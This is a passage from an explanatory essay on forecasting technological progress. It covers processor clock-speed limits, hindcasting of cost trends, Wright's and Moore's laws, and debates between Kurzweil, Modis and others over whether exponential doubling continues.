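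Intel's next desktop processors seem unlikely to change this. Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (2026) described a leaked list in which the top speed is 5.5 GHz, for a chip with 28 cores. Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* noted that this would be lower than the 285K's top speed, although Intel makes the 285K with an older manufacturing process. Intel's rival AMD has stayed at 5.7 GHz since 2022, but in December 2026 TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported a rumour that AMD's next chips will pass 6 GHz.

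#### Where the heat comes from

A processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. To change a signal from 0 to 1, a transistor has to charge the wires and other transistors connected to it. The energy this takes depends on their capacitance, meaning how much charge they hold at a given voltage. The power that a chip uses for switching is

P = aCV²f

where C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed and a is the fraction of the chip that switches in each step. Voltage counts twice because a higher voltage puts more charge on the wires and also takes more energy for each unit of charge. All of this power ends up as heat.

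Raising the clock speed usually requires raising the voltage, because transistors switch faster at higher voltages. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the speed, so a 25% faster clock nearly doubles the heat.

For about 30 years, smaller transistors made up for this. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink every part of a transistor and lower the voltage in the same proportion, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. The middle column of the table shows the effect of making everything 30% smaller, which fits twice as many transistors into the same area. The last column shows what happens if the voltage can't fall.

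| Quantity | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

As long as this Dennard scaling held, each new generation of chips ran about 40% faster and had twice as many transistors, with no extra heat. But a transistor needs a certain minimum voltage, called the threshold, to switch on. Lower supply voltages require lower thresholds, and a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is switched off. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leak roughly tenfold, so by the mid-2000s engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much.

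*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to about 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock speed at around 4 GHz. Intel had already run into trouble by 2004, when it cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Cegłowski mentions that Intel had been working on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts.

Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) disagree that Dennard scaling ended then. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, they compared 4,031 general-purpose and graphics processors released since 2000 and found that power per square millimetre had stayed between about 1.2 and 1.8 watts in most generations. They concluded that Dennard scaling had broadly held until the newest chips.

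This is compatible with Dennard scaling having broken down earlier. Manufacturers can't sell chips that overheat, so they keep the heat per square millimetre roughly constant whether or not shrinking the transistors is enough to do so. They can limit the clock speed or switch off unused parts of the chip. A better test is how much calculation a chip does per watt. With full Dennard scaling and a new generation every two years, this would double about every 16 months. Sun and colleagues found that doubling took three to four years in graphics processors.

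Shrinking transistors still helps, but much less than it used to. Intel's latest improvement to its manufacturing process gives 9% more speed at the same power, or 18% less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake CPUs will use advanced 18A-P node* (2026). This is a refinement of an existing process, so a full new generation should bring more.

### More cores and more specialised chips

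Transistor counts kept growing while clock speed stalled. Sun and colleagues found that the counts were still rising exponentially in 2019, partly because the largest graphics chips were getting bigger. The trend continued after that. A leading Nvidia graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004, and the company's leading AI chip of 2024 had 208 billion. The count doubled about every two years, or every 27 months if we count only one of the two joined pieces of silicon that make up the newer chip.

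Chip designers used many of the extra transistors to build more cores. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two that run at 80% of its speed and voltage. By the cube rule, each uses 51% as much power, so together they produce about as much heat as the original but can do 60% more work. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) explains the same saving and adds the condition that dividing up the work must not take too much extra effort.

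Some work can't be divided among cores. If 5% of a program has to run one step after another, 64 cores finish it only about 15 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. Programmers also had to rewrite their software to use the extra cores, whereas higher clock speeds had made old programs faster automatically. Designers got more done in each clock cycle, but annual speed gains on ordinary programs still fell from about 50% before 2002 to a few per cent by the late 2010s.

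By 2014 some people thought that adding cores had reached its limit too. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* mentions executives at Microsoft and IBM who had recently declared the end of the multicore era. Intel's best mainstream desktop chips had four cores then and have 24 now, although most of the 24 are smaller and slower.

Graphics processors take the same approach much further. Drawing a picture requires similar calculations for millions of pixels, so a chip can do thousands of them at once with simple units that run at modest speeds. In 2019 the most powerful graphics processors could do about ten times as many calculations per second as a typical general-purpose processor. AI later made their market much larger. Their clock speed also tripled, from about 0.6 to 1.8 GHz. They had more room to speed up because they started well below the speeds that caused problems for general-purpose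 processors.

### Why computing kept improving and flight did not

Cegłowski used the story of the airliner to argue that computing was about to level off too. He thought Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but that neither company would, because most people didn't need that much speed.

The claim about aircraft is well founded, since a bomber and a spy plane had both flown at that speed in the 1960s. Cegłowski's 20 GHz processor is more doubtful. A somewhat faster processor was certainly possible, as enthusiasts have pushed desktop chips just past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. But by the cube rule, going from 5.7 to 20 GHz would take 43 times the power.

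He was right that many people had enough computing power. They moved from desktop computers to laptops and phones with slower processors because they wanted something they could carry. But he underestimated how much computation other buyers would want. In 2026 Intel was shifting some of its manufacturing capacity from laptop chips to data centre processors, according to Tom's Hardware.

Those buyers also had a way around the limit on clock speed. A data centre can get an answer sooner by dividing the calculation among thousands of slow processors. An airline can carry more people by adding aircraft, but that doesn't get any of them to New York sooner. Air travel grew enormously after 1960, as computation did after 2005, but the journey took as long as before.

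Clock speed was therefore a poor guide to the future of computing as a whole. Most buyers cared how soon their work was done, not how many steps a processor took per second. But the slowdown did affect programs that can't be divided into parts that run at the same time, and some people still pay extra for a processor that runs a few per cent faster.

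## How well past trends have predicted later progress across many technologies

Airliners and processors are well-known examples partly because their trends ended, so they are a poor guide to how often trends end. A fairer test is hindcasting, in which a researcher forecasts the progress of many technologies using only the data available in some past year, then compares the forecasts with what happened.

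Farmer and Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) for technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The table shows seven of these, followed by two of the 13 they left out. DRAM is the working memory of computers.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Time to halve | Noise |
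|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months | 0.24 |
| DRAM | 37 | −36% | 19 months | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −6% | 12 years | 0.09 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | – | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – | 0.22 |

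The last column measures how much the yearly changes vary around their average, on a logarithmic scale. DRAM's noise of 0.38 means that in about two years out of three, its cost ended up within a factor of 1.5 of what it would have been after an average yearly change.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly exponential improvement in many industries, though usually much slower than in computing. This finding contradicts Bill Gates, who once called exponential improvement rare and said that computing had spoiled everyone.

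### How the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts start from the latest cost and assume that it will keep changing at its average past rate. Each year also brings a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

In this equation, y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is the shock, with standard deviation K (the noise in the table). Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks have a permanent effect because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. Forecasters had usually drawn a straight line through all the past data, which assumes that the cost soon returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

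The forecasts can go wrong in two ways. Over t years, t new shocks accumulate. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, and the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is tK². The drift is also only an estimate, and an average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after t years the mistake is t times as large and its variance is t²K²/m. Adding the two gives

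variance of the error = K²A, where A = t + t²/m

The shocks matter more in short forecasts. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, the uncertain drift matters more.

For DRAM, the drift is −0.45, the noise is 0.38 and there are 36 past changes. The central forecast is that memory will be e^(0.45 × 10), or about 90, times cheaper in ten years. A is 10 + 100/36 = 12.8, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.38 × √12.8 = 1.36, which is a factor of e^1.36, or about 3.9, either way. Memory therefore has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 23 and 350 times cheaper.

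This calculation assumes that the drift never changes, that K is known exactly, and that the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond's data contradict the assumption of independence. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because a bad year tends to follow another bad year. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that 63% of each shock recurs the next year. For DRAM, this widens the range from a factor of about four either way to about six, or between 14 and 560 times cheaper. A range meant to include 95% of outcomes would run from about 2.5 to 3,200 times cheaper.

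### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five most recent changes in cost, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts did not significantly overestimate or underestimate progress. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

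The good fit is less impressive because the figure of 63% for the persistence of shocks was chosen to match the errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%, too low to explain the errors. Some of the extra error may therefore come from rates of progress that change over time. However, forecasts based on longer histories, of up to 16 past changes, were more accurate by about as much as expected if the rates were steady.

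Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their method implies a price of about $0.30 in 2023, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.15 to $0.62. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The price fell a little faster than forecast, but stayed well within the range.

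Expert forecasts have not been clearly better than trend-based ones. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts for six energy technologies. Both tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so trend-based forecasts are not always too optimistic.

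### Error bars for the iPod

Applied to the iPod, the same method gives a forecast that was far too high. Between 2001 and 2007, the storage of the largest iPod sold for $399 or less had a drift of 0.58 a year and noise of only 0.18. From those six yearly changes, the central forecast for 2017 is about 52,000 GB. The one-standard-deviation range, allowing for persistent shocks, is 15,000 to 180,000 GB. The largest iPhone of 2017 held 256 GB, more than four standard deviations below the forecast. Even with such a short history, an error that large should occur in fewer than one forecast in a hundred.

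But six smooth years had made the trend look unusually reliable. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically:

noise ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

A technology improving as fast as the iPod would typically have noise of about 0.46, two and a half times the iPod's own figure. With that noise, the range for 2017 becomes 2,300 to 1.2 million GB, and the chance of 256 GB or less rises to about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is based on costs rather than storage per device. Still, knowing how other technologies had behaved would have made the forecaster much less confident, although the range would have been too wide to be useful for planning a product.

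### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from a study of aircraft manufacturing, that costs depend on how much an industry has produced. Wright's law is the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where a and w are constants. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38, which means that the price falls by 23% per doubling.

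The usual explanation for falling costs is that manufacturers learn by making things. If so, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it. Moore's law, in the loose sense of a steady exponential trend, depends only on time.

Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production, which represents savings from large-scale manufacturing, did worse over short periods. Another formula, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

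Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 technologies, and gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the true figures for future production. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law. This is because the two laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For example, cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall per doubling is the same as a fall of about 11% a year.

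Production fluctuates from year to year, but adding up the years smooths out most of the fluctuations. Suppose production grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Cumulative production also grows by 10% a year, but with a standard deviation of only about two points, according to Lafond and colleagues' formula. Because this growth is so steady, the effect of cumulative production is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

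The laws give different forecasts once annual production stops growing, as is likely when most buyers have enough of the product. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. If this continues for 20 years, cumulative production will double ten more times, and both laws predict that costs will fall by 89%. But if annual production stays at its current level, cumulative production will double fewer than three times. Moore's law still predicts a fall of 89%, while Wright's law predicts 46%. Under Wright's law, progress can therefore slow because buyers have enough, even if nobody decides to stop improving the product.

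Solar power will eventually test whether Moore's law or Wright's law predicts costs better, because installation can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible assumptions about installation.

It's also unclear how much producing more lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices increase sales, so costs and production would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from making more. They also mention studies that found exponential improvement in fields where experience had not grown exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons unrelated to its price. The study found that extra demand did lower costs,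 but that a simple exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

### When one part of the cost stops falling

Even a long trend can reverse. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until about 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 would have had nearly 70 years of falling costs as evidence, and the formula for A would have produced narrower error bars because the history was so long.

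The efficiency of American coal plants had already stopped improving. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Eighty years later the average was about a third, and it stayed there for the next 50 years. Hotter steam at higher pressure would have raised it further, but each increase would have helped less, and the materials required were not worth their cost. Average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising, so American plants had not reached a physical limit.

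The price of coal fluctuated without any long-term trend. Even if building coal plants became much cheaper again, their electricity would still cost at least as much as the fuel used to generate it.

Baumgärtner and Farmer expect something similar for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. A likely reason is that turbines became cheaper per unit of power partly by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install.

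Suppose turbines make up half the total cost, and only they get cheaper, by 4% a year. At first the total falls by 2% a year. After 30 years the turbines cost 71% less, but the total has fallen by only 35%, and it can never fall by more than half. The total falls more and more slowly even though turbines keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. They expect solar power to keep getting cheaper because the cost of panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Their forecasts made without the latest data agreed statistically with what followed. But they had only one worldwide history for each technology, which they considered too little to test the global trends meaningfully, so they relied on earlier tests of Moore's and Wright's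 laws.

### Steps and plateaus

Performance often improves less smoothly than cost. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, a study of 14 technologies in four markets. They found long periods without improvement followed by sudden jumps, rather than the single S-curve that the standard theory predicted. The resolution of the iPhone's main camera, for example, stayed the same for seven years and then quadrupled.

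In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) introduced a forecasting method called Step And Wait. It predicts how long a technology's performance will stand still and how large the next jump will be, based on the history of that technology and others. They tested it on 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, screens and car batteries, by trying to predict the last five years of each one's performance from the earlier data.

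Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods, including two kinds of S-curve. Moore's law did not hold across the markets, or even for every technology within a single market. Jumps were smaller and further apart when more technologies competed in a market. Competition kept improvement going in Adner and Levinthal's simulation, but the rivals there were firms selling the same kind of product, not different technologies competing for researchers and money.

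Part of the irregularity comes from how Sood and colleagues measured performance. They recorded the best product on sale each year, a figure that stays flat until somebody sells a better one. They filled in a year with no record if later records showed that performance hadn't changed, and otherwise treated it as missing. About a tenth of the years are missing, which probably makes plateaus look more common than they were. Performance can also jump while cost falls gradually. Apple, for example, kept the iPod classic at 160 GB for its last five years while disks got cheaper.

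Christensen had already questioned how useful S-curves were for planning. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he found that progress in disk drive components followed S-curves, but some firms got far more out of the old components than others before their curves flattened. He suggested that progress sometimes stalled because engineers expected it to stall and turned to something else.

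Expectations can also keep a trend going. Progress in chips may have been so steady partly because Moore's law forecast it. Sood and colleagues cite Moore's own view that chipmakers invested heavily to reach the performance his law predicted before their competitors did.

### Which technologies are in the data

Farmer and Lafond, Nagy and colleagues, and Lafond and colleagues used largely the same data, so their results are not independent. They chose technologies mainly because cost records were available. Many of these came from studies of how costs fall with experience, and researchers had little reason to include products whose costs did not fall. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased.

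The sample is also an odd mixture. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records stop around 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published a book containing them. Longer records allow more forecasts, so American milk alone accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about one in five. Farmer and Lafond found that it made little difference to give each technology equal weight or to remove half of them at random, but the remaining half came from the same biased sources.

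Leaving out the 13 technologies without significant improvement is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies to keep using each one's full record, including the years they were going to forecast, which a real forecaster couldn't have seen. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse might fail the test and be left out, even though trend forecasts go wrong on technologies like that.

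Most of the records are also short. Only nine of the 53 are long enough for even one 20-year forecast based on five past changes. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production, which excluded any product that stalled and disappeared within a few years.

Production was growing in nearly all these cases. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and Lafond and colleagues included only technologies whose production had grown. The tests therefore provide the weakest evidence about what happens once buyers have enough, which is when the iPod forecast failed.

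Cost per unit is a crude measure of progress too. Television sets became far better as well as cheaper, but cost per set reflects only the drop in price. More importantly, the price of a gigabyte and the number of gigabytes in a device can follow different trends, as they did for the iPod classic. Even with a perfect forecast of the price per gigabyte, Brooks would not have known how many gigabytes people would want to carry.

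## Arguments for and against expecting the doubling to continue

Hindcasts show how often past trends have continued. To judge whether a particular doubling will continue, a forecaster also needs a view of what has caused it.

### A new technology replaces the old one

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, accepts that every technology follows an S-curve but expects progress to stay exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. Over that time, computers went from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits, the only one of these technologies that Moore's law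 describes.

His argument has four steps:

1. Each technology improves exponentially until it has used up its potential, then levels off.
2. As the limit gets closer, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement.
3. They find one in time.
4. The replacement improves at least as fast as the old technology did.

Brooks disputes the third step. In MIT Technology Review, he called deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, an isolated event that had been 30 years in the making. He thought more such events might come, but that no law determines how often.

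Average growth depends heavily on how soon each new technology arrives. Suppose each one multiplies performance by 100 before it levels off. If a new one arrives every ten years, performance grows by an average of 58% a year. If the next one takes 20 years, average growth over that period drops to 26% a year.

Airliners are an awkward case for Kurzweil, because nothing has replaced subsonic jets since jets replaced propellers. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil conceded that transport was at the top of an S-curve. He thought there was little pressure to change this because people could now meet many of their needs by phone or video. But airlines carry more than twice as many passengers as they did then, so people still need to travel. His explanation also implies that the second step can fail, since engineers have less reason to look for a replacement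 once people meet the need in another way.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Kurzweil seems to have picked favourable examples and left out technologies that broke his law. Lanier had made a similar charge, and Kurzweil replied that the more machines he added to his charts, the clearer the trends became. That is a good answer to the objection that he picked convenient computers, but it doesn't address the objection that he picked computing and left out technologies that didn't fit.

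Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a series of S-curves usually forms part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Kurzweil agrees that computing must have a final limit, but expects nobody to get near it this century. The two therefore disagree about how high that limit is, and some of their forecasts can now be checked.

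| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Supercomputers reach 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by 2010 | They got there in 2012 |
| Kurzweil | $1,000 buys the same amount of computing around 2023 | It bought about 50 to 400 times less |
| Kurzweil | Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts were still rising in 2024 |
| Modis | Chips level off at no more than 8 times their transistor count of about 2012 | Apple sold a chip with 30 times as many in 2023 |
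| Modis | Internet use levels off at 72% of Americans, and for the time being at 33% of people outside the US and EU | It passed 90% in the US and half the population elsewhere |

(The range for 2023 comes from Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card. The smaller shortfall assumes very low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for much of AI.)

Kurzweil expected progress to be faster than it was, and Modis set the ceilings on growth much too low. Modis did expect internet use to grow again after a lull of about a decade, but it kept growing without one.

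Modis has also tried to measure change as a whole from the dates of major milestones in history, such as the printing press and the internet. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) calculated that an exponential trend would have produced five new milestones in the previous 20 years or so. He had seen none, and he expected the next around 2033. A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone, dated it to 2023 and predicted the next for 2050 to 2052. A count that can change so quickly depends heavily on which events the researcher considers important, so it is poor evidence for either side.

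### Improvements multiply

Kurzweil also pointed out that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. Suppose a computer's speed on some task depends on the number of transistors, the work each transistor does and the efficiency of the program. If each of these improves by only 26% a year, the speed doubles every year, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2.

| Components still improving | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
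|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| Two | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
| One | 3 years | 10-fold |

A trend with several components can continue after losing one, though at a slower pace. Moore lengthened his doubling time in 1975 for this reason.

But multiplying the components doesn't explain why any of them should improve exponentially. Suppose each gains a fixed amount every year, equal to 26% of its starting level. The computer's speed still doubles in the first year, but after ten years it is only 47 times what it was at the start, and each doubling takes longer than the last. To keep the growth exponential, engineers would have to keep finding new components to improve.

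The components also have to be independent, and often they aren't. For example, faster clocks and more tightly packed transistors both produce heat, so chipmakers had to give up some of one to get more of the other. Some components also add up instead of multiplying. If a job takes an hour of calculation and an hour of fetching data, a processor that is twice as fast saves only a quarter of the total time. Anyone who splits a trend into components, as many estimates of AI progress do with computing power and better algorithms, has to check whether the components are independent and whether they multiply.

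### Better technology helps to make better technology

Engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers. Kurzweil built a simple model of this, with two assumptions. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give the equation for exponential growth, dx/dt = kx. When Kurzweil added the fact that spending on computers was growing as well, the model produced growth faster than exponential. (The formula he printed for this case grows more slowly than his own equations imply.)

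The result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, that doubling the technology exactly doubles the rate of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a more general equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, and r measures how strongly better technology speeds up progress. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

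| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes 41% longer | 75 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.5 | takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |

If r were 1.5, any number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, because some limit would stop it first. Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge, because growth is exponential only at exactly that value. So the fact that better tools help to make better tools is not enough to predict steady doubling, since it is just as compatible with progress that slows down.

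Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves thought that progress would slow. In a passage that Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length, they argued that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Understanding the brain therefore gets harder as researchers learn more about it. Allen and Greaves called this effect the complexity brake, and in Ord's equation it lowers r.

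AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes how Allen used the idea against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity, a break in history caused by superhuman AI, by 2045. Allen argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. Creating that software would require researchers to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, because science progresses irregularly and the complexity brake applies to both brain research and AI.

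AI Impacts objected that Allen gave no measures of progress. Without them, it is hard to tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will reach it by a particular date. AI researchers have since advanced much faster along the third route than Allen expected, without a detailed understanding of the brain. He may still be right about brain science, but a slowdown there doesn't slow the other routes.

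One of Kling's readers pointed out that a new theory can sometimes remove the obstacle to progress, as Newton's did. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew about. The blog Nintil asks why problems should get harder faster than tools get better. CERN is far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its engineers have computers and materials that she did not. Nintil admits to having no good explanation, and the question probably has no general answer, but economists have measured which effect was stronger for chips.

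### Planning for the trend

One of Kling's readers preferred the name "coordination brake", because most problems now involve a long string of steps and nobody benefits until someone has solved them all. For example, a new generation of chips needs new light sources, lenses, masks and chemicals, which come from different companies. A supplier that finishes its part early has nothing to sell until the others finish theirs.

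The industry dealt with this by planning together. In the early 1990s the American chipmakers' association began publishing a roadmap, which later became international. It listed the dimensions and performance that chips should reach in each of the next 15 years or so, and marked in red the targets nobody yet knew how to meet. A lens maker could then invest for a particular date, knowing that the other suppliers were aiming for the same one.

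Some people think this explains Moore's law. Kurzweil mentions Randy Isaac, a research head at IBM, who described the law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil doubted this explanation with good reason, since his chart shows that computing was already getting cheaper exponentially decades before anyone drew up a roadmap. The roadmap may still have made progress steadier and somewhat faster.

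A plan can't remove a physical obstacle, though. The 2001 roadmap expected clock speeds of nearly 29 GHz by 2016, but the best desktop processors that year ran at a little over 4 GHz because heat limited their speed. Planning doesn't make the factories affordable either. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about 25 in the early 2000s to three, and the last international roadmap came out in 2016. Forecasters can reasonably give some extra weight to a trend that a whole industry is working to continue, as long as the companies can still afford the next step.

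### New uses raise the level that counts as enough

In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil explained why software still felt slow on much faster computers. Faster machines would soon have eliminated the delays if people had been content with the same functions, but people kept asking for more. The level of performance people consider good enough can therefore rise as performance improves.

Graphics chips are probably the best example. In the 1990s Nvidia and its rivals developed them for computer games. Players paid for faster chips to get more detailed scenes, and that income funded the next generation. In the early 2000s researchers found that they could use the chips for scientific calculations, at first by encoding their data as images. Nvidia made this much easier in 2007 with CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs for its chips.

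Training a neural network, the kind of program behind deep learning, is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Like drawing a picture, this work divides into a huge number of similar small calculations. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for games to train an image-recognition network in less than a week. Their network won a major competition with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and other researchers quickly adopted the method.

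Gamers alone would not have paid for chips to improve as they did in the three years to January 2025. In the year to January 2022, Nvidia got more revenue from games ($12.5 billion) than from data centres ($10.6 billion). Three years later, its annual revenue from games had slipped to $11.4 billion, while its revenue from data centres had grown to $115 billion.

Nobody designing graphics chips in 1999 could have counted on their later use in AI. The chips were good enough for AI in 2012 because video game players had paid for each step along the way, and Naik thought an exponential trend needs every step to be paid for. New uses can also disappear. Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of graphics cards until September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency they were mining, switched to a system that didn't need them.

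A new use may also require a different kind of improvement. AI needs many simple calculations at once and fast access to memory, so demand for it led chip designers to concentrate on those but did not get clock speeds rising again.

Some products are more likely than others to find new uses. Computation and storage can serve purposes that nobody has thought of yet. But frequencies above the range of human hearing have no other use on a music disc, so buyers had no reason to want them later. The iPod's storage was an intermediate case, because new uses for portable storage did emerge, but on phones.

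### Nothing physical grows without limit

Everyone in this debate accepts that exponential growth has to end. Modis quotes Moore himself as saying that "no physical thing can continue to change exponentially forever", but we can't use this principle to predict when the exponential growth will end.

A physical limit is little help in forecasting when doubling will stop. The iPod's storage stopped doubling once it reached 160 GB, for reasons unrelated to how many bits its atoms could hold. That model weighed about 160 grams, so it contained a few trillion trillion atoms, and it stored 1.3 trillion bits. If the limit is one bit per atom, storage could have doubled about 41 more times, which at one doubling a year would have taken until about 2048.

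Predictions that a limit is close have often been wrong too. According to Modis, in 1995 Moore expected five more generations of chips, and when he later put the end at around 2015, he still expected three more. Kurzweil's date of 2019 was based on the size of atoms, which seemed to leave no room for smaller components. But manufacturers found other ways to fit more in. Makers of flash memory, for instance, have been stacking storage cells in layers since 2013, much as Kurzweil had predicted when he wrote that chips would grow upwards.

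A physical limit rules out forecasts that go past it. Before a technology reaches the limit, a forecaster has to look at costs and needs.

### Most things don't improve like chips

In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes about energy and food, argues that the rapid improvement of chips has given people unrealistic expectations of everything else. Modern life depends on producing food, energy and materials and on moving people and goods. Smil calculated how fast some of these have improved. The last column follows from his rates.

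| Measure | Period | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | +2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | +1.5% | 47 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 13 years |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 years |
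| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years |

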